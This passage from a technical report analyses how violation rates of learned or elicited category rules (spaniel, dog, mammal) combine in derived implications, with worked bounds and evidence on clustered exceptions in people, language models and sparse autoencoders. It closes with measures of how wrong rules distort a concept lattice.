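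The gap is larger in another of their examples, where the conclusion is that ten names all refer to the same object. The premises are 45 statements, one for each pair of names, that the two names refer to the same object, and each has an uncertainty of 10%. A proof from nine premises that link all ten names bounds the conclusion's uncertainty at 90%, and using the redundancy among all 45 lowers the bound to 50%. Adams and Levine then treat the premises as reports with independent errors and assume that every way of grouping the names was equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, even if each report has only a two-thirds chance of being correct, the probability that the names do not all refer to one object is at most 2%.

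They call such inferences "deceptively deductive". The conclusion follows logically from the premises, but confidence in it depends on an unstated assumption about how errors occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* cites them as defenders of the view that probability logic belongs entirely to deductive logic. On that view, the worst-case bounds are part of logic because they depend only on which combinations of true and false statements are possible. Independence is a further claim about the world that needs evidence.

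In the running example, it is natural to assume that spaniels are typical, meaning that they break r2 as often as other dogs do and r3 as often as other furred vertebrates do. At each step, about one spaniel in 100 would then fail, so S → M would have at most about three exceptions. These make up 0.03% of all items, one seventeenth of the worst case.

Nothing in the rules or their violation rates supports this assumption. The model might do badly on wet, long-haired dogs, and spaniels might make up most of the photographs of such dogs. Checking the assumption requires measuring how often spaniels break r2 and r3, but anyone with labelled spaniels can directly count how many the model does not classify as mammals. The assumption is therefore most tempting for rare categories, which have too few items to check it.

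Failures of r1 and r2 cannot be independent. An item that breaks r1 is not a dog, and an item that breaks r2 is a dog, so no item can break both. If the failures were independent, a few items in a large enough collection would break both. Juba's 2019 paper explicitly does not assume that attributes are independent, and the sum bound does not require independence either.

### Chaining learned rules

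Leslie Valiant's *Robust logics* (2000) develops a theory of reasoning with imperfect rules. Large systems of handwritten logical rules tend to be brittle because the people who write them cannot use every term consistently. Valiant proposed learning the rules from examples instead, with a known limit on their error, and proved that chaining such rules is efficient and keeps the error in the conclusion bounded. Juba's 2012 paper pointed out that the union bound applies to every valid form of deduction, not only chaining.

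The theory can also be used in reverse, to find how accurate each rule must be to keep a conclusion's error within a chosen limit. Cheng (2018), in *AI Reasoning Systems*, divides the tolerable error by both the size of the rule set and the number of objects in the situation. For a hierarchy of single items, dividing by the number of distinct rules in the derivation is enough. To keep the error of S → M within 0.3%, each of its three rules could have an overall error rate of up to 0.1%. Rules r1 and r2 meet that standard and r3 does not, although dividing the 0.3% unequally could allow r3 a larger share.

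*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) applies the theory to language models. It proposes adding explicit markers to the training text that show who did what to whom, so that the model can learn rules about these relations and chain them. Valiant suggests that if each rule is 90% accurate, one might guarantee 80% accuracy for a chained conclusion. This agrees with the sum bound for two rules, whose 10% errors add up to 20%. With ten such rules, the errors would add up to 100%, so the sum bound would guarantee nothing.

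Valiant's rules, unlike the expert's, are approximate equivalences, so they must be right about when a label does not apply as well as when it does. The base rule r3 is only the implication that furred vertebrates are mammals, and a dolphin without fur is consistent with it. The equivalence "something is a mammal exactly when it is a furred vertebrate" would fail for the dolphin. An equivalence is harder to satisfy but supports more conclusions, including that something is not a mammal.

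Rules that can predict both presence and absence may contradict each other. In the deduction procedure that Cheng describes, a contradiction leads to the answer "unknown", which gives some warning that a rule has failed. The expert's base rules can only add attributes, so if r3 wrongly adds "mammal" to an item, no other base rule can contradict it.

The 2026 paper proposes a new method but reports no experiments with it. Valiant also acknowledges that a trained network may learn a function other than the explicit rules, so the proof gives only heuristic support for what happens inside the network. An elicited hierarchy avoids this problem because its rules are explicit and describe only the labels the model assigns. The sum bound applies to those labels however the model produces them.

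Valiant's guarantee also assumes that the rules remain as accurate when applied to new situations, including those partly filled in by earlier reasoning steps. Similarly, a hierarchy's violation rates must stay the same on new items for the bound to hold. If r3's overall rate rose from 0.4% to 2% in a new collection and the other rates stayed the same, the bound for S → M would rise from 0.51% to 2.11%.

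## Why derived claims about rare categories can fail badly

The bound of 0.51% on exceptions to S → M is a share of all items, but every exception is a spaniel, and only 100 of the held-out items are spaniels. So S → M could fail for 51% of spaniels, even though each of the three rules it is derived from fails on only 1% of the items it applies to.

The same calculation works for any derived implication A → B. Suppose its derivation uses k base rules, nᵢ items satisfy the premise of rule i, and cᵢ is that rule's conditional violation rate. The rule then has cᵢnᵢ exceptions. Every exception to A → B breaks at least one of the rules, so we can add up their exceptions and divide by n, the number of items that satisfy A:

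conditional violation rate of A → B ≤ c₁(n₁/n) + c₂(n₂/n) + … + cₖ(nₖ/n)

Each rate is multiplied by the size of the rule's premise relative to the derived premise. For S → M, this gives 0.01 × (1 + 10 + 40), or 51%. Rule r3 contributes 40 of the 51 percentage points only because furred vertebrates are 40 times as common as spaniels. If all three premises covered the same number of items, the rates would add up to 3%.

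### How 51 spaniels can fail

The following collection of 10,000 items reaches the bound:

| Number of items | Attributes | Base rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | r1 |
| 10 | S, D | r2 |
| 40 | S, D, F, V | r3 |
| 49 | S, D, F, V, M | none |
| 901 | D, F, V, M | none |
| 3,010 | F, V, M | none |
| 5,989 | other closed sets, such as those of rocks and lizards | none |

The collection has 100 spaniels, 1,000 dogs and 4,000 furred vertebrates, and each base rule fails on exactly 1% of the items it applies to. Someone who tested the rules one at a time would see nothing unusual. But all the exceptions to r2 and r3 are spaniels, so r2 fails on 10 of the 99 spaniels that the model labels dogs, and r3 fails on 40 of the 89 that it labels furred vertebrates.

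If spaniels broke each rule as often as other items do, about 3% of them would fail S → M. But the rate would be zero if the exceptions to r2 were all poodles, those to r3 were all cats, and the one spaniel that breaks r1 were labelled a mammal but not a dog. The base rules' rates are the same in all these cases.

Other derived implications have smaller ranges:

| Derived implication | Items that satisfy the premise | Highest possible rate | Rate if exceptions are spread evenly |
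|---|---|---|---|
| D → M | 1,000 | 5% | about 2% |
| S → F,V | 100 | 11% | about 2% |
| S → M | 100 | 51% | about 3% |

D → M and S → F,V each use two rules, but the worst case for S → F,V is more than twice as bad. This is because there are ten times as many dogs as spaniels, but only four times as many furred vertebrates as dogs.

### The exact guarantee for two steps

For a chain of two rules, A → B and B → C, Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2016), in *Transitivity in coherence-based probability logic*, worked out exactly what the confidences guarantee. Let x be the confidence of B → C and y the confidence of A → B. Their result also needs t, the share of items with A among all items that have A or B. For t above zero, the confidence of A → C is at least:

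max{0, xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t}

Counting items shows where this comes from. Suppose x and y are both 99%, 1,000 items have A, and t is 0.1. Then 10,000 items have A or B. Ten of the items with A lack B, so 9,990 items have B, and about 100 of those lack C. In the worst case, all of these 100 have A, and the ten items that have A but lack B also lack C. That makes about 110 exceptions among the 1,000 items with A, so the guaranteed confidence is about 89%.

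With both rules at 99%, the guarantee depends heavily on t:

| Share t of items with A among those with A or B | Guaranteed confidence of A → C |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.970 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 |
| 0.02 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

In all four rows, A → C might also have no exceptions. For two steps, the guarantee equals the size-ratio bound. For example, dogs make up about a quarter of the items that are dogs or furred vertebrates, and both methods guarantee D → M a confidence of at least 95%. Gilio and colleagues proved that every value in their range is possible, so nobody can improve the size-ratio bound for two steps without more information about the data.

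Without any information about t, the two confidences guarantee nothing, even when both are 100%, because the framework allows A to have probability zero. If t is above zero, two perfect rules do guarantee a perfect conclusion. Gilio and colleagues compare this requirement to existential import, the traditional assumption that "every spaniel is a dog" presupposes that there are spaniels. For imperfect rules, a t above zero is not always enough. At 99% confidence, the guarantee disappears once t falls to about 1%.

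The lower bound never decreases when x, y or t increases, so if these values are uncertain, a cautious low estimate of each still gives a valid guarantee.

### Why a confidence threshold does not carry over

Suppose someone accepts every rule with a confidence of at least 99% and expects the derived implications to meet the same standard. Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno (2019) studied when this expectation is justified in *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications*. In their definition, a set of rules entails a conclusion at a given threshold if the conclusion reaches that threshold in every dataset where all the rules do.

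Exact implications are transitive, so A → B and B → C give A → C. Transitivity can fail when the confidence threshold is below 100%, because most items with B may lack A. Those items can keep the confidence of B → C high even if every item with both A and B lacks C.

Augmentation, the principle that adding attributes to a premise cannot make a true rule false, also holds only for exact implications. Atserias and colleagues imagine many items with attributes A and B and a single item with A and C. The confidence of A → B can be arbitrarily close to 100%, but the confidence of A, C → B is zero because the only item with both A and C does not have B.

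A derived implication can therefore fail badly even when its derivation uses just one base rule. "Every furred vertebrate spaniel is a mammal" follows from r3 alone. In the collection with 51 failing spaniels, it fails for 40 of the 89 such spaniels, or 45%.

Measuring each later step only on items that have the starting attribute solves the problem. If A → B and A,B → C each have a confidence of at least 99%, then A → C has a confidence of at least 0.99², or 98%. The second rule is measured only on items with A, so successes among cats can no longer hide failures among spaniels. For S → M, the rules to test are S → D, then S,D → F,V, then S,D,F,V → M. If each has a confidence of at least 99%, S → M has a confidence of at least 97%. In the collection with 51 failures, the three confidences would be 99/100, 89/99 and 49/89. Their product is 49%, which is the true confidence of S → M.

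These tests need about as many spaniels as a direct test of S → M, but they also show where the failures occur, in this case mostly at r3. Confidence still falls over a long chain, and ten steps at 99% each guarantee only about 90% overall.

Testing attributes separately also weakens the guarantee that members of a category have all of them. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, studies how the range of possible probabilities for a conclusion widens as the number of premises grows. If 99% of spaniels are furred and 99% are vertebrates, only 98% are guaranteed to be both. With 100 such attributes, there might be no spaniel with all of them. Testing the joint conclusion F,V (furred and vertebrate) avoids this loss.

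### Rules that do pass on their confidence

Some derived rules do meet the same confidence threshold as the original rule. Atserias and colleagues restate an earlier result that moving attributes from a single rule's conclusion to its premise, or dropping them from its conclusion, cannot lower its confidence. Their example uses data on the 2,201 people aboard the Titanic. At a threshold of 54%, the data support the rule that people travelling third class were adult men who died. It follows that at least 54% of the men travelling third class died.

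Of the 45 statements that follow from the running example's three short base rules, only six are certain to reach 99% when the base rules do. Four of these are the statements the expert confirmed, and the other two are "furred dogs are vertebrates" and "vertebrate dogs are furred".

The textbook form of the canonical basis, with its full closures as conclusions, does much better:

- S → D,F,V,M
- D → F,V,M
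- F,V → M

If each of these rules has at least 99% confidence, so do all 45 statements. Each statement with "spaniel" in its premise follows from the first rule by moving or dropping attributes. The long and short forms generate the same nine concepts, but 99% confidence for the long form is stronger evidence. In the collection with 51 failing spaniels, the long rule for spaniels would have 49% confidence and fail the test.

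Several rules can together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Suppose at least 90 of 100 spaniels are furred dogs, and at least 90 are vertebrate dogs. Then at least 90% of the spaniels that are both furred and vertebrate must be dogs. A furred vertebrate spaniel that is not a dog breaks both rules, so it counts as one of the ten exceptions each rule allows. If there are ten such spaniels, the other 90 must all be furred vertebrate dogs, and the conclusion holds for 90 out of 100. If there are five, each rule allows only five more exceptions, so at least 85 of the other 95 are furred vertebrate dogs, and the conclusion holds for at least 85 out of 90.

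This inference works at thresholds of 50% or higher, but not at lower ones. At a 40% threshold, the spaniels could be 40 furred dogs that are not vertebrates, 40 vertebrate dogs that are not furred, and 20 furred vertebrates that are not dogs. Both rules would then reach the threshold, but no furred vertebrate spaniel would be a dog.

Atserias and colleagues call such a turning point the critical threshold. It depends on the rules and the conclusion's premise. To find it, they give each rule a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For each possible kind of item that does not meet the conclusion's premise, they take the rules that apply to it and calculate what share of their total weight belongs to the rules it satisfies. They then choose the weights that make the largest of these shares as small as possible, and that share is the critical threshold. In the spaniel example, a furred dog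 that is not a vertebrate satisfies one of the two rules, and a vertebrate dog that is not furred satisfies the other. Equal weights are therefore best, and the threshold is 50%.

When the confidence threshold for k rules is at least (k − 1)/k, the critical threshold cannot matter, and whether the conclusion must also meet the confidence threshold depends only on which attributes appear in which rules. A 99% threshold is high enough for any set of up to 100 rules.

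However, a stricter threshold does not guarantee that S → M will meet it. A derived rule inherits the threshold only if the premise of every rule used lies within its own premise, and r3's premise, "furred vertebrate", does not lie within "spaniel". If all three base rules had a confidence of 99.9%, the worst-case error rate for S → M would fall from 51% to 5.1%, but its confidence still might not reach 99.9%. Atserias and colleagues add that useful combinations of several rules seem to be extremely uncommon in real data.

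Rules without exceptions are more useful than approximate ones. Every member of the Titanic's crew was an adult, so a conclusion that would otherwise need two approximate rules needs only one. Similarly, if r3 had no exceptions, D → M would inherit the 99% confidence of r2, and the worst case for S → M would fall from 51% to 11%. Broad rules near the top of a hierarchy are therefore the most valuable to make exact. But a rule with no exceptions in the held-out data may still have some elsewhere.

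### Exceptions in human categories

The 51% figure requires all the exceptions to fall on one small category. The oldest evidence on whether anything like this happens comes from studies of people. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked 20 students whether chairs, beds, lamps, shelves and cases are kinds of furniture. The students also judged whether 80 specific objects belonged to these categories and whether they were furniture. A second experiment with 22 students used 121 objects and eight general categories, including machines, tools and pets.

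In 22% of the relevant cases in the first experiment and 21% in the second, a student accepted that an object belonged to a category and that the category belonged to a more general one, but denied that the object belonged to the general one. The totals used for these percentages include objects that the student did not place in the narrower category. When those objects are excluded, Hampton's counts give violation rates of 34% and 36%.

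The exceptions were not spread evenly. Hampton compared halves of the data and found that, for most categories, the students made exceptions of the same objects:

| Object and category | Students who placed the object in the category | Of these, students who denied that it was furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Ski lift chair, as a chair | 16 | 13 |
| Car seat, as a chair | 18 | 10 |
| Deckchair, as a chair | 20 | 7 |
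| Car wing mirror, as a mirror | 15 | 15 |

All the students in the table had accepted that chairs or mirrors, respectively, were furniture.

Hampton chose about a quarter of the objects to produce such cases, so the percentages don't show how common exceptions are in everyday categories. Some exceptions may also come from ambiguous words, since a car headlight is a "lamp" in a different sense from a table lamp. Hampton checked this with 44 objects on which the students disagreed. If ambiguity were the whole explanation, students who avoided the contradiction should have denied, for example, that a headlight is a lamp at all. Only about half of their responses fitted that pattern, and about as many put the object in both categories.

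In Hampton's explanation, people judge category membership by resemblance. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it. Chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and stand in homes. The car seat shares few of those features, so people count it as a chair but not as furniture. If a trained model also classifies by resemblance, the implication from a category to a broader one is likely to fail for the category's unusual members, and exceptions to a broad rule would be concentrated in particular subcategories.

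After judging all the counterexamples, the students in Hampton's second experiment were just as confident as before that the narrower categories belonged to the general ones. Hampton concluded that they took "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. An expert asked to confirm a rule may read it the same way and agree despite knowing of exceptions, so the question should explicitly cover every item.

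### Transitivity in language models

Tests of language models usually use the names of categories rather than individual items. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, found that the predictions of BERT, a language model from 2018, were not fully transitive. Their test used about 4,000 pairs of word senses, according to Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. When a classifier using BERT's internal vectors got both steps of a chain right, it also got the direct link right about 80% of the time.

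Cao and colleagues consider this kind of test too easy because the classifier's training data included indirect links as well as direct ones, so the classifier could have learned transitivity from the examples instead of finding it in BERT's vectors. However, the missing 20% may include mistakes by the classifier, so it does not measure BERT's own inconsistency. In their own study, they used over 6.8 million examples and several types of language model, and concluded that the models' vectors reflect the properties of one-way relations, such as "is a kind of", only moderately well.

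One can also compare a model's answers with each other. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) did this with a model trained to recognise relations between words, and found violations of transitivity in every language tested. This kind of test is more relevant to a recovered hierarchy, which describes the model's own labels whether or not they are correct. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet.

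These results show that a model can accept two steps and still reject the conclusion. However, they treat each category as a single case, so they cannot show what share of the photographs labelled "spaniel" would lack the label "mammal". Most of the models are also several years old. The results support the suspicion that exceptions cluster, but they provide no rate to use in the bound.

### A general feature with a hole in it

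Sparse autoencoders provide an example of almost perfect clustering. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity that learns a large set of features and represents each input with only a few of them. Researchers try to interpret the features, for instance as "this word starts with S".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one's role. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word. The model had the information that "short"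 starts with S, even though the general feature was inactive.

The cause is that training rewards sparse autoencoders for using few active features. Whenever "short" is active, "starts with S" should be active too, so the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by building the general information into the specific feature. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, notes that this incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, and a hierarchy is made up of such pairs.

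Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, the autoencoder's version of feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present.

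In this experiment, feature 1 always implied feature 0, but the autoencoder's readings violated this implication every time. The autoencoder missed feature 0, the more general feature, in 20% of the inputs that should have had it, and all of those inputs belonged to one rare subcategory. Its miss rate on that subcategory was 100%, which the 20% average did not show.

The effect also occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested on a language model, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or with fewer features active at once. Their measure probably understates the effect, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates.

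Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, applied formal concept analysis to 36 autoencoders for the same model. They used spelling categories that are nested by definition, since every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each category, they chose the feature that was active on the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) while still covering 70% of the category. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% had features that were strictly nested in the same way. In many of the others, both categories had the same feature.

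Part of this could come from the 70% criterion, which allows a general feature to miss up to 30% of its category. But about 27% of the pairs had features that were not nested at all, compared with 1.4% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the narrower category with a random subset. So the general features had gaps in real subcategories far more often than they would if the gaps were random.

Some gaps were more concentrated than others. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens, and a single feature associated with "st" was active on 306 of them. Elsewhere, many features for particular words or word stems each accounted for about 1% of the misses. Nearly all the features that took over such tokens were also active outside the general category. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that absorption can be an overlap between the model's own concepts and need not involve a narrow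 category inside a broad one.

Absorption is mainly evidence about reading errors. Someone who used these features to fill in the table of attributes would record false violations, concentrated in a few special cases, even if the model followed the hierarchy perfectly. A second reading method, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples, can expose these errors if someone checks the rare categories separately.

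### Testing rare categories directly

These studies make it unreasonable to assume that exceptions are spread evenly, though none gives a typical degree of clustering for a hierarchy elicited from an expert. The safest approach is to test derived implications with rare premises on items that satisfy the premise.

The size-ratio bound shows which implications need further testing. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, D → M meets it even in the worst case and needs no further test. S → M needs one because its worst-case rate is 51%. A random collection would need 10,000 photographs to supply 100 spaniels, so searching specifically for spaniels is more efficient. The number needed depends on how precise the estimate must be.

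One can test many conclusions at once by testing S → D,F,V,M, which has the whole closure as its conclusion, instead of S → M alone. If this rule fails for 3% of spaniels, each of the 32 statements in the example with "spaniel" in the premise fails at most 3% of the time.

The premise refers to the model's label, so the collection should include items that the model wrongly places in the category, in the proportions expected in use. A search for photographs of real spaniels will miss a fluffy cushion that the model labels a spaniel, and such mistakes are especially likely to lack the other labels. The choice of items should not depend on whether they satisfy the conclusion. Calculations of overall violation rates must exclude the extra spaniels, because including them would make spaniels seem far more common than they are.

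A good result for spaniels in general does not guarantee one for every group of spaniels. Suppose three of 100 spaniels fail the test and only five of the 100 wear collars. If all three failures wear collars, the rule fails for three of those five, or 60%. Anyone who plans to rely on the hierarchy for spaniels with collars has to collect and test those too.

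## How wrong implications change the concept lattice, and how to measure the change

A rule's violation rate doesn't measure how much the rule affects the recovered hierarchy, because the rate is based on items and the hierarchy consists of concepts. In the held-out data, 40 items break r3 and only one breaks r1, but dropping r1 from the rules adds seven concepts to the hierarchy, while dropping r3 adds three.

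### Dropping a rule

A set of attributes is closed when it obeys every rule. Removing a rule leaves fewer conditions to meet, so every closed set stays closed. If the rule didn't follow from the others, at least one more set becomes closed.

| Rule dropped | Number of concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | |
| r1: S → D | 16 | {S}, {S, F}, {S, V}, {S, M}, {S, F, M}, {S, V, M}, {S, F, V, M} |
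| r2: D → F,V | 21 | twelve, including {D}, {D, M} and {S, D, M} |
| r3: F,V → M | 12 | {F, V}, {D, F, V}, {S, D, F, V} |

The number of concepts added by removing a rule depends on the rule's position in the hierarchy. Rule r1 is the only link between "spaniel" and the other attributes. Without it, "spaniel" can be present or absent in each of the eight closed sets of D, F, V and M, which gives 16 closed sets. Rule r2 links the lower half of the hierarchy to the upper half. Without it, each of the three closed sets of S and D can combine with any of the seven of F, V and M, which gives 21. Rule r3 excludes only the four sets that contain F and V but not M, and r1 already excludes one of them, {S, F, V}.

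If r2 is true of the model but the expert never confirmed it, all twelve extra concepts are fictitious. One of them is {D, M}, a category of dogs that are mammals but neither furred nor vertebrates, and no item has exactly those attributes.

### Admitting an exceptional item

Dropping r1 changes the hierarchy more than a single exception requires. One can instead add only the concepts that the exception needs. Suppose the item that breaks r1 has the labels S, F, V and M but not D. The new hierarchy must contain the set {S, F, V, M}. It must also contain the set of labels that this set shares with each existing concept, because any two concepts in a lattice have a closest common generalisation. These shared sets, such as {F, M} and {F, V, M}, are already closed, so the hierarchy gains only one concept, for a total of ten.

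Dropping r1 adds seven because "spaniel" is connected to "furred", "vertebrate" and "mammal" only through "dog". Dropping r1 therefore also discards S → F,V,M, even though the exceptional item satisfies it. Admitting the item has the same effect as replacing r1 with S → F,V,M.

One new item can at most double the number of concepts. Let X be the item's set of attributes and C₁, …, Cₙ the existing closed sets:

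- The new hierarchy needs all the old closed sets and all the overlaps X ∩ Cᵢ. It then contains X too, since X is its own overlap with the set of all attributes.
- It needs nothing else. The overlap of X ∩ Cᵢ with Cⱼ is X ∩ (Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ), and Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ is an old closed set.
- There are at most n different overlaps, so the new hierarchy has at most 2n concepts.

Adding a single item can double the number of concepts. Suppose the model has assigned a sixth attribute, "in colour", to every item so far, so that all nine concepts include it. Then somebody adds a black-and-white photograph of a cocker spaniel with all five other attributes. Its overlap with each concept is that concept without "in colour", which gives nine new concepts and 18 in total. A black-and-white photograph of a rock would have added only one.

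Exceptions to the same rule can also have different effects:

| Attributes of the exceptional item | Rule it breaks | Concepts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| S | r1 | {S} |
| S, F, V, M | r1 | {S, F, V, M} |
| S, D | r2 | {S, D}, {D} |
| F, V | r3 | {F, V} |
| S, D, F, V | r3 | {S, D, F, V}, {D, F, V}, {F, V} |

The item in the last row adds exactly the concepts that dropping r3 would add, so a single spaniel of this kind is enough to cancel r3. The exception {F, V} adds fewer concepts, because the implication that furred vertebrate dogs are mammals still holds.

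Duplicate items don't change the lattice, so 40 identical exceptions have the same effect as one. In the collection where 51 spaniels lack the mammal attribute, the exceptions have only three distinct attribute sets: {S}, {S, D} and {S, D, F, V}. Together, these sets add six concepts to the expert lattice's nine, so an exact lattice built from that collection would have 15. Exceptions that make up 0.51% of the items would therefore increase the number of concepts by two thirds.

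### False rules and missing rules

A false rule removes categories from the hierarchy, whereas a missing rule adds spurious ones, as the dropped rules did. Suppose the expert confirms M → V, forgetting that the model does not label the cartoon whale or the plush rabbit a vertebrate. The sets {M} and {F, M} are then no longer closed. The closure of {M} becomes {V, M}, so the cartoon whale moves into the dolphin's category. The plush rabbit likewise moves into the cat's. The hierarchy shrinks from nine concepts to seven.

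A false rule can also make a true rule add a wrong label. If the expert confirmed that every vertebrate is furred, the closure of the lizard's set {V} would gain F. Rule r3, which is true, would then add M, a second wrong label, and put the lizard in the same category as the cat.

Some concepts cannot disappear alone. According to Wild, removing one closed set leaves a valid hierarchy only if that set is not the overlap of two larger closed sets. The set {M} is the overlap of {F, M} and {V, M}, so any false rule that deletes {M} must also delete at least one of those two. For example, the false rule M → V deletes both {M} and {F, M}.

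The three base rules are slightly false of the model, so accepting them deletes categories that an exact lattice would include, such as the six in the collection with 51 failing spaniels. This loss matters only if the failing items form a kind that the hierarchy should recognise.

### Two distances between hierarchies

The Horn distance between two hierarchies is the share of all possible attribute sets that are closed in one but not the other. Logicians call these implications Horn formulas. The closure disagreement rate is the share of attribute sets whose closure differs between the two hierarchies. With five attributes, there are 32 possible sets. The table compares each changed hierarchy with the original, which has nine concepts.

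| Change | Concepts | Horn distance | Closure disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop r1 | 16 | 7/32 (22%) | 8/32 (25%) |
| Drop r2 | 21 | 12/32 (38%) | 18/32 (56%) |
| Drop r3 | 12 | 3/32 (9%) | 13/32 (41%) |
| Admit {S, F, V, M} | 10 | 1/32 (3%) | 8/32 (25%) |
| Add M → V | 7 | 2/32 (6%) | 2/32 (6%) |

The closure disagreement rate is always at least as large as the Horn distance. If a set is closed in one hierarchy but not in the other, its closure is the set itself in the first and a larger set in the second. The two closures differ, so every set that counts towards the Horn distance also counts towards the closure disagreement rate.

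The reverse fails when a set is closed in neither hierarchy but has a different closure in each. Dropping r3 creates only three closed sets, but it changes the closures of 13 sets because r3 supplies the last step of many derivations. Without r3, "mammal" is missing from the closure of {F, V} and from the closures of the 12 sets that contain "spaniel" or "dog" but not "mammal".

Borchmann and colleagues give a smaller example with attributes a, b, c and d. The true rules are a → c and c,d → a, plus a rule that nothing has a, b and c together. An approximation keeps c,d → a and replaces the other two with the rule that nothing has a. Of the 16 possible attribute sets, two are no longer closed, {a, c} and {a, c, d}, so the Horn distance is 12.5%. But the approximation wrongly rules out five sets, including {c, d}, so its closure disagreement rate is 31%.

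Neither measure records how far apart two closures are. Dropping r1 and admitting {S, F, V, M} to the hierarchy both change the closures of the same eight sets, those with "spaniel" but not "dog", so both changes count as 25%. But the closure of {S} loses four attributes when r1 is dropped, and only "dog" when {S, F, V, M} is admitted.

### When a useless hierarchy scores well

A rule set under which every combination of attributes is impossible has no closed sets and hence no categories. Its Horn distance from the running example is 9/32, or 28%, because the two differ only on the nine real concepts. By this measure it is closer to the true hierarchy than r1 and r3 are without r2.

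The problem gets worse with more attributes. The closed sets of a real hierarchy make up a tiny share of all attribute sets, and the Horn distance of the empty hierarchy equals that share. One mushroom dataset often used for testing has 119 attributes and 238,710 closed sets, fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible sets. Borchmann and colleagues point out that a good score is then very easy to achieve, so they also use the closure disagreement rate, which they call strong approximation. By this measure, the empty hierarchy in the running example scores 100%, the worst possible result.

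A table of the 13 airlines in the Star Alliance before 2002, and which of nine regions each flies to, shows the difference on real data. Its canonical basis has 13 rules. In 2017, Borchmann and colleagues ran a randomised algorithm on this table that looks for a basis within a chosen Horn distance (the tolerance) of the true one. The algorithm stops when enough randomly drawn attribute sets reveal no disagreement. The percentages below come from counting over all 512 sets of regions.

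| Rule set for the airline table | Horn distance | Closure disagreement rate | Airlines that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at a tolerance of 0.1 | 0.4% | 16% | 1 of 13 |
| Found at a tolerance of 0.5 | 11% | 73% | 11 of 13 |
| Everything is impossible | 5% | 75% | 13 of 13 |

Borchmann and colleagues judged the second rule set hardly usable because it ignores so many of the airlines. It includes the rules that no airline flies to the Caribbean, that none flies to the Middle East and that none serves both Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It loses 19 of the 25 concepts that cover at least one airline and adds 38 false ones. Yet its Horn distance is only 11%, and the empty hierarchy's is even lower, at 5%.

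The first rule set differs from the canonical basis in one rule. The true rule is that an airline serving Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, Europe, the United States and Canada also serves the Middle East. The algorithm instead returned the rule that an airline serving those five regions plus Latin America and Mexico serves every region. This rule is false because Lufthansa serves all seven but not the Caribbean, and the algorithm's random draws did not include Lufthansa.

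Borchmann and colleagues write that this false rule still has very high confidence. By the usual definition its confidence is zero, because Lufthansa is the only airline that satisfies the premise, and it violates the rule. The violation rate is low only when measured across all airlines, at one in 13. The replacement deletes Lufthansa's category and adds one false category, so the Horn distance is only 2/512. But it changes the closures of 80 sets, including {Africa, Canada}, whose closure no longer contains the Middle East.

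### Counting rules

Precision and recall also compare a recovered rule set with the truth, but unlike the two distances, they separate false rules from missing ones. In the 2017 study, precision is the share of recovered rules that are true, and recall is the share of the canonical basis that follows from the recovered rules. A sound rule set therefore has 100% precision, and a complete one has 100% recall.

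They also depend on how one writes the rules. In the textbook form, where each conclusion is a full closure, two of the running example's three rules still follow if r1 is missing. Only one follows if r2 is missing, and none follows if r3 is missing, because all three conclusions include "mammal". Dropping r3 thus gives the lowest recall of the three but the smallest Horn distance. Measured against the short rules r1, r2 and r3, recall would be two thirds in every case.

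Borchmann and colleagues tested their algorithm on 2,835 tables from BibSonomy, a website where people share bookmarks and references. Each table had 12 attributes, and the canonical bases had between 1 and 189 rules. The average Horn distance was always below the tolerance, usually well below. Precision and recall over rules were close to 100% at strict tolerances but fell steeply as the tolerance grew.

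Borchmann and colleagues also generated 4,500 random tables with ten attributes. They excluded tables with fewer than ten rules in the canonical basis, where a single false rule would affect the results too much, which left 3,939. At a tolerance of 0.01, precision and recall averaged 99.9%. At looser tolerances, the results varied much more from table to table than for BibSonomy. They suggest that small bases may explain the weaker results, since many of these tables had only 10 to 30 rules and a few mistakes still made a large difference.

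These results are encouraging, but the algorithm could consult the true table whenever it needed to, and its only errors came from unlucky draws. Somebody reconstructing a model's hierarchy may have errors in the table itself. Yang and Lee used the same rule-based precision and recall in their experiments on rare diseases, where language models decided which disease had which symptom. They scored the individual table entries as well:

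| Model | F1 for table entries | F1 for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.46 | 0.30 |

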